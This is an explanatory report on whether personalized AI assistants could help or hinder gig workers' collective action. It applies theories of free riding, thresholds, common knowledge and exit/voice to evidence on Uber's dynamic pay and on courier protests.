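# Personalized AI assistants and people's capacity for collective action

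## What collective action requires and where an assistant could change it

Collective action is people acting together, as in a strike, a petition or a joint bargain over rent, to get a result that none of them could get alone. Social scientists have long tried to explain why it often fails to happen among people who all want the same thing, and why it sometimes breaks out unexpectedly. Someone with a grievance can now take it to a personal AI assistant before mentioning it to anyone in the same position. Such an assistant is an AI system that remembers one user, tailors its answers to that user and may act on the user's behalf.

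Suppose a ride-hailing driver whose weekly earnings have fallen by a fifth on the same hours asks an assistant what to do. The assistant might suggest working more Friday evenings and fewer Tuesday mornings. It might offer to draft an appeal to the company from the driver's trip records, or give the address of a drivers' group whose members' pay fell in the same weeks. Any of these could be sound advice. The new schedule and the appeal can each help the driver even if every other driver's earnings keep falling, and the schedule probably works best if few others know about it. The drivers' group, however, can do very little until many drivers join. The advice drivers usually get could therefore affect people who never asked for it.

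### Assistants and their users

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies. It describes assistants that run on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), keep a lasting memory, use outside tools and carry out tasks. Many of these assistants are still designed around one person. The standard chat format has a single slot for the user, and developers commonly reduce feedback to one score, which leaves no room for several people with different aims and different authority. Chen and colleagues call this the single-user assumption. They worry mostly about what happens when an assistant's use also involves housemates, colleagues or bystanders. But the assumption also affects the drivers. If a thousand of them take the same complaint to an assistant, each has a separate conversation and can't see the other 999.

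Chatbot use is now common in the United States. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May poll in which 65% of adults had used an LLM in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The Pew Research Center found that fewer adults, 49%, use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Differences in wording and sampling presumably explain the gap. Heavy use is growing faster than overall use. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman) reports that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, based on polling by Ipsos and the research group Epoch AI.

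Far fewer people let an assistant act for them. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, describes a June survey of 7,675 US adults in which 8% used agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The 40% in the title is a loose measure because it counts anyone who picked at least one task from a list. The most popular task, booking a restaurant, drew 12%. As Rijo notes, the public relations firm behind the survey also sells help with appearing in AI answers, so it has a reason to want high figures. None of these polls measures how many people have an assistant that remembers them between conversations. Probably only a minority of people have an assistant like the one in the driver's case, with both memory and the power to act.

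Four ideas published between 1965 and 2001 explain much of what makes it hard for that driver to join others in demanding better pay. They predate such assistants, so applying them to assistants is this report's inference.

### Free riding

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal and how to reach it. The reason is that they would be working for a collective good, which nobody can in practice keep from the rest of the group once one member has it. If the drivers in a city win a higher rate for all drivers, a driver who paid no dues and went to no meetings gets the raise too. Enjoying what a group wins without sharing the expense or work of winning it is called free riding.

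Suppose that a raise would be worth $500 a year to each of 1,000 drivers, and that campaigning for it costs each of them $50 in time and dues. If they all contribute and win, each comes out $450 ahead. But one driver's contribution might raise the chance of winning by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth 50 cents to that driver, so contributing isn't worth the $50. If there were only five drivers, one contribution might raise the chance by 20 points, which is worth $100, so contributing would make sense. Olson made an exception for small groups for this sort of reason, though he expected even them to contribute less than would be best for them.

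One objection to Olson's argument is that each member will foresee the whole campaign collapsing if everyone withholds dues, and so will pay. Olson replied that in a large organization nobody notices one missing payment, so nobody else changes plans because of it. Another objection is that loyalty or ideology will lead people to contribute. He replied that patriotism is about as strong a bond as there is, yet no major modern state has managed to live on voluntary contributions. Large groups therefore need either compulsion, which he thought most unions could not survive without, or a separate benefit that only contributors get. For drivers, that might be legal help for members.

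An assistant that faithfully calculates what benefits its one user could well reach the same result and advise the driver to skip the dues. It could also make contributing easier by writing the letter or finding the meeting. In the example, however, the cost would have to fall from $50 to under 50 cents before the driver gained by contributing.

### Thresholds

In Olson's argument, every member of a large group has much the same reason to stay out. But people differ in how much they will risk, and they watch one another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model on these two facts in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for that person, who then joins in. In a strike, one of his examples, being among the few who take part is dangerous, so teachers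 without tenure should have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square who might riot, but the arithmetic is the same for drivers deciding whether to log off for a day. Each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts without waiting for anybody. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 would still act, but nobody would join, because everyone else would need to see at least two people act first.

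| People already acting | First crowd: people with a threshold no higher than that | Second crowd: the same count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (it stops here) |
| 2 | 3 | – |
| 99 | 100 | – |

Let *r(t)* be the share of people acting at time *t*, and let *F(x)* be the share whose threshold is *x* or less. Then *r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*, and the process stops when *F(r) = r*. The first crowd stops at 100% and the second at 1%, although their average thresholds are almost the same, at 49.5 and 49.51. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

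The evenly spaced thresholds in this example are somewhat contrived, but the same jump occurs with less regular ones. Granovetter tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As long as the standard deviation stayed below about 12.2, no more than about six people out of 100 acted. Just above that value, nearly all of them did. He also imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99%. About half of those crowds would produce one rioter or none, because the draw had missed the people needed to start a riot.

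Friends' influence can change whether a person joins. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 of 100 people have joined, which is too few. But this person knows 20 of the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives friends double weight. The count becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Yet in most of the settings that Granovetter and his co-workers simulated, friendship reduced the most common result for the first crowd from 100 people to one. The second crowd changed little, rarely growing beyond five or ten people.

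Small changes in what people know or are advised can therefore have large effects in either direction. An assistant that plays up the risk of losing the account may raise a driver's threshold from 1 to 2. One that explains the driver's legal protection may lower it back to 1, and then all 100 act. In the textbook case, one person's threshold changes at random, but many people use the same few AI models and could get similar advice in the same week. If cautious advice raised every threshold in the first crowd by one, nobody would be left at 0 to act first, so nobody would act. How much this applies to actual drivers depends on how their thresholds are distributed. With some distributions, a little advice either way would change very little.

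### Common knowledge

In the second crowd, 99 people stay out because each is waiting to see others act first. Yet all 100 would be content if they acted together, because with 99 others taking part, nobody's threshold is too high. If they could agree beforehand, and each could count on the rest, all 100 could act at once.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe asks what people must know before they can act together. When each person wants to join only if others do, each must hear the call to act, know that the others heard it, know that the others know everyone heard it, and so on without end. A fact known in this way is common knowledge. In Chwe's example, two colleagues are at opposite ends of a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to have a drink. Each would get off only if the other did. Both hear the shout, but if neither can tell whether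 the other heard it, both may stay on. If they catch each other's eye as the friend shouts, the invitation becomes common knowledge at once, without either having to reason through each level.

Chwe's political examples also depend on the difference between what everybody knows and what everybody knows that others know. When the Egyptian government tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Any customer could notice a smaller loaf, but could not be sure how many other people had noticed. During the 1996 Republican primary, callers for Bob Dole's campaign phoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying they carried much the same message as the campaign's television commercials. Chwe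 replies that someone watching a commercial knows that others are watching it too, while a voter who gets a call has little idea whether anybody else got one. People can also badly misjudge each other's opinions when those opinions stay private. He cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation and 72% believed that most whites in their area did.

An assistant's reply resembles the phone call. Ten thousand drivers could each learn from an assistant that pay has dropped across the city without any of them knowing that the others had learned it too. A service could avoid this by showing every driver who reported a drop how many others had reported one, and by making clear that they were all seeing the same number.

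How much such a number would help depends on which problem the drivers have. Chwe separates coordination problems, in which people want to take part if others do, from free-rider problems, in which they would rather leave it to the others whatever the others do. A driver with a coordination problem may join immediately on hearing that a thousand colleagues are just as angry, while Olson's driver, who has a free-rider problem, still keeps the $50. Some scholars think that protest is more often a coordination problem, and Chwe adds that even punishing free riders requires coordination, because few people want to do it alone.

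### Exit and voice

A dissatisfied driver can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided active responses to a worsening relationship into exit and voice. Exit means withdrawing, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a driver signs up with a rival app. Voice means trying to repair the relationship by complaining, protesting or proposing something better. From exit, a company learns that something is wrong but seldom what. Voice gives it more information, but takes more effort and can bring reprisals. The driver who gets a better schedule in the opening case uses neither exit nor voice. The driver stays, adapts and says nothing, so the company doesn't learn that anything is wrong.

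Exit and voice affect each other. A credible threat to leave gives weight to a complaint, but actual leaving tends to weaken voice, because the people who go are often the ones who would have complained loudest. In Hirschman's best-known case, the most demanding parents at a public school move their children to private schools, and the parents who remain have less chance of getting the school improved. Loyalty matters in his account because it keeps such people from leaving for a while and gives them a reason to speak up. An assistant that finds a better-paying app in seconds makes exit easier. That could give the drivers who stay more bargaining power, or it could draw away the drivers most likely to lead them.

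In later work, Hirschman adopted a distinction between vertical voice, which people address to those in charge, and horizontal voice, the talk among the people affected. He considered horizontal voice a precondition for organized vertical voice. He also thought the free-rider argument did not apply to horizontal voice, since grumbling to colleagues takes almost no effort and people do it anyway. When an assistant drafts an appeal for one driver, the driver uses vertical voice without first talking to other drivers.

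### From a private complaint to a joint bargain

Between the fall in pay and a new rate lie several steps, and an assistant could make a difference at each.

The drivers first have to compare grievances, because a driver who blames the drop in pay on a slow month has nothing to raise with anybody. Comparison is hard when software sets pay for each worker or job and the company publishes no rate. If enough users agreed to pool their trip records, assistants could show whether the drop was widespread. An assistant with only one driver's history may instead attribute the drop to that driver's habits.

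Drivers then have to learn that others share the grievance, and that those others also know it is shared. A public count of the drivers who share it would help. But a driver who gets a patient, useful answer from an assistant in private may have no reason to bring the matter up in the drivers' group chat, where the others would have read it.

Whether a person decides to join in depends largely on what they believe about the risks and about everyone else. An assistant could hold a user's pledge to log off and release it only once 500 others had also pledged, so that nobody had to go first. It could also emphasize what the user personally stands to lose, or follow Olson's reasoning about individual gains and losses and recommend waiting for the others to win.

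Organizing takes a lot of dull work, and assistants are good at tasks such as translating notices, keeping lists and scheduling meetings. But members who phone people to fill a meeting also get to know each other and find out who is good at getting people to come, so a group that leaves the calls to software may get a full meeting but end up without leaders.

When people bargain as a bloc, they agree to accept or refuse the same terms. Assistants acting for a thousand drivers could all check an offer against those terms at once and give the same reply. But they could also make it easy for the company to offer a few drivers a little more to drop out. An assistant told only to get its user the best deal might accept before the other drivers had heard of the offer, especially if the company controls the assistant.

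## Individualized pay and the difficulty of comparing grievances

A published rate makes a pay cut easy to notice. Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay* presents the accounts of 11 British app workers (drivers, couriers and others who get jobs through a platform's app). One of them, Vladimir, started driving for Uber in London in 2016, when he could use a spreadsheet to calculate a trip's exact pay from its mileage and time. If Uber had lowered the rate, every driver would have seen the same cut and known that it applied to the others. Vladimir now has a phone full of screenshots and still can't tell how Uber calculates its offers.

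The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, published Sharp's report and wants the government to end "dynamic pay", its term for individualized pay with no published rate. Sharp argues that dynamic pay undermines collective bargaining because it leaves no wage rate to negotiate over. Dynamic pay also causes problems much earlier, when workers are still trying to find out whether they share a grievance.

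### From a published rate to a separate offer

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how Uber changed its British pay system in stages. At first a driver earned a flat amount per mile and per minute, less a fixed commission of 20%, later 25%. Uber then added other factors and began to quote fares up front, based on predicted distance and duration. Mehmet, another driver in Sharp's report, says that when passengers ask for the longer but faster motorway route to the airport, Uber won't pay for the extra miles.

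In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were workers, not independent contractors. Passengers began to pay Uber directly the following year, and the commission disappeared from drivers' payment records. In February 2023 Uber announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it covered the whole country. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary independently. Uber calculates them from the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors it doesn't disclose.

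Uber also removed the passenger's fare from the driver's weekly statement and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Since about the start of 2025, the app has shown drivers a weekly average of Uber's share, but not its share of each trip. Drivers could check a payment under the original system using only the published rate, but now they would need to know the passenger's fare and what other drivers got for similar trips.

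Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark described this kind of imbalance in a 2016 case study of Uber's drivers. They argued, according to Binns and colleagues, that Uber controls drivers partly by knowing much more than they do and partly by invoking technology and algorithms. Khurram, a London driver in Sharp's report, similarly complains that Uber answers objections by pointing to "the system", as if Uber did not run it.

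The legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying people different hourly amounts for broadly similar work, under formulas that keep changing and draw on detailed data about conditions and behaviour. She compares such work to gambling in a casino, because workers can no longer count on steady work to bring a stable income. This kind of discrimination doesn't require singling out a protected group, but it can still affect some groups more than others. For example, Zara, who drives in the Midlands, avoids working nights because she feels unsafe, so she misses the hours when fares are often highest.

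### Telling a pay cut from bad luck

Suppose a driver's hourly earnings vary from week to week with a standard deviation of £3, because of things like the weather or a run of short trips. The platform then cuts every driver's pay by £1 an hour. If the driver compares the four weeks before the cut with the four weeks after, luck alone would typically shift the result by about £2.12, which is 3 × √(1/4 + 1/4), so the driver has little chance of spotting the cut. If 100 drivers average their comparisons, and their luck is independent, the typical error shrinks to about 21 pence, roughly a fifth of the cut.

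However, luck isn't always independent across drivers. A quiet month or a recruitment drive affects every driver at once, and averaging their hourly earnings won't distinguish either from a pay cut. To identify a pay cut, drivers need to compare pay for similar trips, preferably along with the passengers' fares.

A driver who can't make the comparison has several other explanations. Khurram lists the time of day, local demand, the number of drivers nearby, his distance from the job, the customer's rating and his own. He now works twelve hours a day instead of ten. Vladimir works seven days a week and says he has made up for each of Uber's cuts by driving more. Some drivers also blame each other. In a workshop Binns and colleagues held with 15 drivers, participants suggested that newer drivers were taking badly paid jobs that experienced ones would refuse. They may well have been right, but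 a driver who believes this has a complaint against other drivers as well as Uber.

### Whether pay depends on who the driver is

The evidence that pay varies from trip to trip is strong. There is much less evidence that an individual's own record affects the amount.

The most direct evidence comes from Uber, whose chief executive told investors on a call in February 2024 that the company had moved from flat time and distance towards an estimate for each trip "based on the driver". He said the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", using drivers' preferences and patterns of behaviour. His remarks don't establish how much a driver's history changes the pay on offer, or whether two drivers parked side by side would get different offers for the same passenger.

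Some workers have their own theories about how apps set their pay. Claude, who delivers food for Deliveroo and Uber Eats, told the TUC that a courier who keeps accepting £3 will keep getting offers of £3. Mehmet suspects a cap on his earnings, because they stay about the same however many hours he works. Both could be right, but Claude also believes that the app sends a single order to 20 or more couriers and gives it to whoever accepts first. If so, low offers would persist whenever enough couriers were short of work, even if the app kept no profile of Claude.

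Binns and colleagues found, if anything, a small difference in the opposite direction. Drivers whose hourly pay held up after dynamic pricing tended to accept more of the jobs they were offered. One likely reason is that accepting more jobs means less unpaid waiting. The comparison was exploratory and covered Uber drivers, so it can't rule out what Claude describes in food delivery. Sharp cautiously defines dynamic pay as "potentially personalised" but later attributes the differences between the Uber drivers to what appear to be personalized decisions. The trip data do not establish this. A better test would compare the offers that several drivers received for the same job at the same moment.

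### What the pooled records revealed

Binns and colleagues got their data through the right of individuals, under UK and EU data protection law, to demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, made the requests for drivers who had signed an affidavit allowing it. Each response typically contained 40 to 45 disorganized files. The researchers built software to clean and join the files, removed names and email addresses, and replaced each driver's ID with a code. They ended up with data on more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers from 2016 to 2024.

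The drivers helped choose what to measure. They cared particularly about waiting time, which Uber doesn't count as work. An employment tribunal had ruled that working time includes all the time a driver is logged on and available. One driver called the chart line based on the tribunal's definition "the real line".

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
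| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's revenue per driver hour on a trip, after the driver's pay | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The hourly pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjust for inflation, and exclude drivers' costs such as fuel and insurance. Pay fell by 14% with waiting time included but by only 3% without it, so much of the loss came from time spent waiting. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent longer waiting for a job than carrying passengers. The figures in the last row compare January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024, and exclude Uber's other costs.

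Uber's mean share of the fare stayed the same while its median share rose because the shares had spread out. Uber now keeps more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it pays the driver more than the passenger paid. Shares of 5%, 29%, 29%, 29% and 33%, for example, have a mean of 25% and a median of 29%. The total Uber keeps can also grow while its mean share stays the same, because it takes larger shares of more expensive trips. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £50 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps £21 of the £60 total, or 35%.

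The drivers also fared differently from one another. Of the 114 with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. Their pay then diverged, though the gap narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. Binns and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in hours worked or years of experience. Average pay for the 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than in the whole sample, presumably referring to the unadjusted figures, because it is not larger than the inflation-adjusted drop.

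If two of the 114 drivers had met at random and compared notes, there would have been about a 30% chance that one had gained and the other had lost. They could easily have concluded that the one who lost was doing something wrong.

The evidence that pay became less predictable is more mixed than the paper suggests. The researchers trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as distance and time of day, and tested them on trips from other years. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below zero is worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. At least some of the old patterns survived, though, because a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. Models trained on 2023 trips also did well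 on 2024 trips, which suggests that drivers could eventually learn the new patterns.

Uber disputes the findings. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, it called some of the claims "totally false" and said it did not recognise the figures. Uber pointed out that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it and receive a weekly breakdown of their earnings. It also said that its average share over a week had been stable for several years but could vary between drivers. This is compatible with the study, which also found a stable mean. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because Uber subtracts passenger discounts and outside fees from its share and the researchers did not. Uber's reported reply leaves open whether a driver's own record affects the offer.

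The study covered only 258 drivers from a British workforce of about 100,000, and people who sign up with a campaigning nonprofit may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The nonprofit, Worker Info Exchange, had a stake in the result. The BBC says the group commissioned the study, while Binns and colleagues describe a partnership and credit an Oxford University programme with supporting the work. They also say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing too, and drivers in the workshop spoke of 10,000 new arrivals.

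Even so, the 93 drivers who lost money could not have learned from their own files that they were in the majority. Somebody had to combine the records, which was slow because Worker Info Exchange had to press platforms to answer, often with complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. In the United States, two other projects pool information that workers supply themselves. Shipt Calculator tracked pay among workers for the delivery company Shipt and showed that a new pay algorithm affected them unevenly. FairFare estimates Uber's share of fares, and it influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers a ride's fare, distance and direction before they accept it. Sharp wants unions to have a collective right to such data, so that they don't have to assemble it one request at a time.

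Drivers wanted the information for different purposes. Some in the workshop said that charts of falling pay would help them decide whether to leave Uber, which is a way of escaping low pay rather than contesting it. Others compared their pay with what passengers said they had paid and concluded that Uber was "robbing us and the customer". Under a fixed commission, drivers gained whenever passengers paid more. Now that fares and drivers' pay vary separately, drivers have more reason to join with passengers. Worker Info Exchange has used the findings in its campaigns, but the study did not measure whether they led any driver to join one.

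### When everyone objects to the same software

Workers who can't compare their pay can still object to the method used to set it, which applies to all of them. Drivers in the workshop repeatedly brought up dynamic pricing, and one said they had agreed to it only because they had no other option. App workers have also refused jobs together and formed unions, despite having no shared workplace.

Workers can more easily see that they share a grievance when their employer gives them all the same tool. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reports that Politico's newsroom introduced AI reporting tools without the union's permission, and the tools made mistakes. The union forced the company into arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. Reporters there could tell that their colleagues had the same problem without seeing anyone else's pay records.

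Surveys of American workers find more unease about AI's effect on workers in general than about its effect on their own jobs. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), funded by the progressive economic policy group Groundwork Collaborative, polled 1,533 people in the labor force in June. It found that 67% said AI would make the worker experience worse, and 30% said it would improve it. Among employed people asked about their own jobs, only 6% expected AI to replace them, and another 24% expected it to make the job worse. A third expected an improvement, and another third expected no effect. Many people evidently think AI will hurt workers in general but have no complaint of their own to take to a colleague.

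Monitoring may be a more immediate grievance. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, ran a poll with David Binder Research in May 2026. Its *New Polling* reports that 94% of respondents said workers should know if AI is monitoring them, but only 7% of those currently working said their employer had told them how or when it does. Respondents also trusted unions more than employers or either political party to protect workers from AI. However, the federation sponsored the poll to test its own programme, and trusting a union to deal with AI doesn't mean a respondent would join one.

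In a survey of 665 in-house lawyers, human resources staff and executives by the law firm Littler, 87% thought that unions would use worries about AI to stir up interest in organizing over the coming year, and 9% said their organizations were very prepared for labor problems arising from AI (Carolino, 2026, *Less than a fifth of US employers proactively talk to workers*). Littler represents management and sells advice on such problems. The survey also measured what employers expect unions to do, which is weak evidence of how workers will respond.

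Gallup (2026) found in August that 71% of Americans approved of unions, and Pantazi (2026), in *A record 47% want stronger unions*, reports record support for making them more powerful. Neither question was about AI. According to Axios, 11.2% of workers had union representation in 2025.

Existing unions have negotiated specific terms on AI. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, its president told Axios. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a ban on replacing actors with AI replicas without their consent. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, management must notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools. Evidence that AI is leading workers to form new unions is harder to find. One unionized software engineer described a "large groundswell" of organizing among tech workers, but only 4.4% of workers in computer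 occupations had union representation.

### Explaining one record or comparing many

The drivers in these studies had spreadsheets, charts and help from a nonprofit. None of the findings are about personal AI assistants, so any claim about what an assistant would change is an inference.

An assistant with access to one driver's records could still calculate hourly pay after accounting for waiting time and fuel, organize Vladimir's screenshots, file a data request and interpret the 40-odd files that came back. It would have more trouble explaining a fall in pay. With only that driver's history, it may blame the driver's habits and recommend, for instance, accepting more jobs. That could be good advice for one driver, but if thousands followed it, the platform would fill badly paid trips more easily and all the drivers could end up worse off. A more careful assistant would explain that one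 driver's record isn't enough to tell a general cut from bad luck, and would suggest where to find other records for comparison.

An assistant service with many drivers among its users could make the comparison itself, if they consented. It would need each driver's time logged on, trip length, distance, pay and, where available, the passenger's fare. In the earlier example of a £1 cut, about 18 drivers with four weeks of records on each side of the cut would bring the typical error down to 50 pence. Agreeing to share records through an assistant would also take much less effort than signing an affidavit and waiting for a company to respond. Drivers would still have reason to be careful, since trip records reveal where they have been and could show a company who is comparing pay.

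Even with participants' consent, it is unclear what the service should do with the comparison. It could tell a driver that pay on similar trips had fallen for four out of five participants, or use the same records to tell the driver that one in five had done better and offer to copy those participants' schedules.

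## How app workers without a shared workplace have acted together

In October 2016 about 300 cyclists were delivering meals in Turin for Foodora. They had no depot and received their orders through an app. Foodora had begun paying new riders per delivery instead of per hour. When it announced that all riders would be paid per delivery, a group of them logged off together, picketed around the city and asked customers to boycott the app.

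Scattered work and individualized pay make it hard for app workers to find out what they have in common, but they have still acted together. They have talked at the places where they wait for jobs, agreed to turn down the same badly paid orders and, since 2024, used new laws that let contractors bargain. As far as the evidence shows, none of them relied on a personal AI assistant. They used messaging apps, Facebook groups and contact lists supplied by a state agency, so their experience is only a point of comparison for what assistants might do.

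### Waiting points and group chats

In *Riders on the Storm*, Tassinari and Maccarrone (2020) compared the Turin protest with strikes at Deliveroo in London and Brighton. They interviewed 15 riders and trade unionists who had been directly involved, and others who knew the disputes well. They also read more than 500 news articles, press releases and Facebook posts, and sat in on four meetings of riders.

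The London dispute began in August 2016, when Deliveroo, like Foodora, announced a switch from hourly pay to pay per delivery. About 150 moped drivers gathered outside its head office, many cyclists joined them, and hundreds of couriers logged out of the app on and off for six days. Deliveroo agreed not to impose the new system and offered a voluntary trial with a month of guaranteed wages. Foodora conceded less, raising the fee per delivery and arranging discounts on bike repairs but refusing to restore hourly pay or treat riders as employees. It also didn't renew the contracts of some of the most active protesters.

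Both companies had announced a single change that was plainly bad for most riders, so riders didn't have to pool records to discover that they shared a grievance. Uber also announced dynamic pricing, but British drivers couldn't tell from the announcement who would be worse off.

Deliveroo and Foodora couriers still needed a place to talk, and they found it where they waited for orders, in the same squares and parks and outside the same busy restaurants. An app managed them, so there was usually no manager within earshot. Riders who had got to know each other there swapped phone numbers, then handed out flyers and held meetings in the same places. One Brighton rider said a shortage of work helped, because "when there is less drops then people tend to gather".

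Group chats served much the same purpose. Some were set up to allocate shifts or solve practical problems, and riders began to complain in them. Later, riders set up their own WhatsApp groups, where they also helped each other with punctures, accidents and shift swaps. A complaint in a group chat comes close to Chwe's common knowledge, because members can see that the others have received it, and any replies show who agrees.

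Existing friendships also mattered. In London, networks of Brazilian moped drivers were central to the first protests. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain, which became involved afterwards, ran social events and cycle repair sessions, partly to give riders a reason to spend time together.

Even so, most couriers did not take part. Interviewees estimated that 15% to 25% of the workforce did, mostly regular riders who depended on the income and knew each other. Some others helped in less risky ways, by staying logged off without joining a picket or by slipping protest flyers into customers' food bags. In Granovetter's terms, a rider whose threshold for picketing was too high might still have had a low enough threshold for staying logged off.

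The companies also learned to respond to protests. Riders in Brighton said that after the first protests Deliveroo sent more orders to moped drivers, whose discontent over pay then subsided. Interviewees described bonuses timed to coincide with planned strikes. Because turnover was high, people who didn't know each other gradually replaced the original protesters, which made the workers easier to divide.

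Tassinari and Maccarrone picked cities where protests had happened and interviewed mainly people who took part. They acknowledge that they can't explain why other riders stayed away. Two such cases also can't show how often couriers share a waiting point and a group chat but never strike.

### More strikes without a supervisor

*Delivering Solidarity*, sociologist Ya-Wen Lei's 2021 study of food couriers in China, offers a better comparison because it covers two ways of organizing the same job. China's two main delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, ran some of their operations through stations, where couriers had a supervisor and colleagues. They ran others as gig platforms, where software assigned each order based on the courier's location and performance. Lei drew on fieldwork, 68 interviews and 87 cases of strikes and other mobilizations, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

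The gig couriers struck more than the station couriers, although they were more isolated, which suggests that a shared workplace was not what mattered most. The gig couriers distrusted the software's decisions and had no manager to complain to in person. Their contracts also let the company change fees and rules whenever it liked. Station couriers could take complaints to someone, which probably defused some disputes before they spread. In the terms Hirschman borrowed from the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell, the gig platforms had closed off vertical voice (complaining to those in charge), and the couriers turned instead to horizontal voice (talking to one another).

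Couriers complained in social media groups, but a strike usually grew from a core of four or five people who often met for dinner after work. Those who started strikes tended to work full time and earn more than average, and some had learned how to protest while working in factories. The core then recruited about ten others to patrol the streets, where they attacked couriers who were still working or damaged their scooters. These patrols were a violent form of the compulsion Olson described. Restaurant owners, who resented the platforms' fees, sometimes rewarded strikers with free food.

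Several times, the companies backed down at least partly. However, the Chinese government tolerated small courier strikes because it did not see them as a threat to stability, so the results may not hold where the authorities or the companies respond differently.

### Counting protests worldwide

Case studies like these can't establish how common such protests are. Umney et al. (2024), in *Platform labour unrest in a global perspective*, tried to count them for the Leeds Index, a database of protests by platform workers. They searched a global news database for 36 large platforms and words such as "strike", "log-offs" and "court", which returned 385,364 articles from January 2017 to August 2020. Software removed duplicates and irrelevant stories, and the researchers and nine postgraduates read the remaining 2,023. They also added 160 Chinese events from a separate strike map. They identified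 1,271 separate protests in 57 countries.

| Feature of the protest | Share of the 1,271 events |
| --- | --- |
| Meal delivery | 53.7% |
| Ride-hailing | 43.2% |
| Grocery delivery | 2.1% |
| Courier services | 1.1% |
| Strike or log-off | 38% |
| Demonstration | 36% |
| Legal action | 15.8% |
| Informal group of workers took part | 79.7% |
| Mainstream union took part | 20% |
| Grassroots union took part | 13.1% |

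The last three rows overlap because several kinds of group could join the same protest. Workers without formal organization took part in about four out of five protests, so they rarely waited for a union to bring them together. About a third of the protests involved workers from more than one platform. Drivers and couriers often use several apps, so they have colleagues at more than one company.

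Most protests involved between 11 and 99 workers, and most lasted about a day. Dispersed workers could evidently mobilize, but only 4.6% of the protests led to something lasting, such as a works council, a union or a collective agreement.

WageIndicator's *Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest* has since grown to almost 2,000 protests. It omits disputes that never led to a protest, and the news coverage it draws on misses small actions and varies with press freedom. The index therefore shows that app workers can act together, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a particular group with a grievance is to do so.

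### Declining on purpose

Couriers can put pressure on a platform without stopping work. In the United States, two DoorDash couriers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, promoted a campaign called #DeclineNow, in which couriers turned down any order that paid less than $7. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the campaign's Facebook group had nearly 40,000 members. Levy and Kanelopoulos reasoned that when a courier declines an order, DoorDash offers it to another courier, often for slightly more, so if enough couriers refused, the software would raise the pay without any negotiation.

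Suppose an order starts at $3 and rises by 25 cents after each refusal, so that it takes 16 refusals to reach $7. If four in five couriers follow the campaign and the fifth accepts anything, an order will pay only about $4 on average, because it soon reaches someone who takes it. If 19 in 20 follow the campaign, the average rises to about $5.66. A few couriers who accept everything can therefore undo much of the work of a large majority, and they also gain from it. A courier who takes the order at $4 earns a dollar more because four others refused it.

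Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025) analyzed this problem in *Decline Now*, using a mathematical model and simulations of the campaign. In their model, refusing low-paying orders always raises workers' average earnings, but an individual courier gains by taking part only when couriers don't greatly outnumber orders. With a larger surplus, couriers who refuse orders lose out to those who don't, which is Olson's free-rider problem again. Sigg and colleagues suggest that couriers could reduce the surplus by organizing themselves into shifts.

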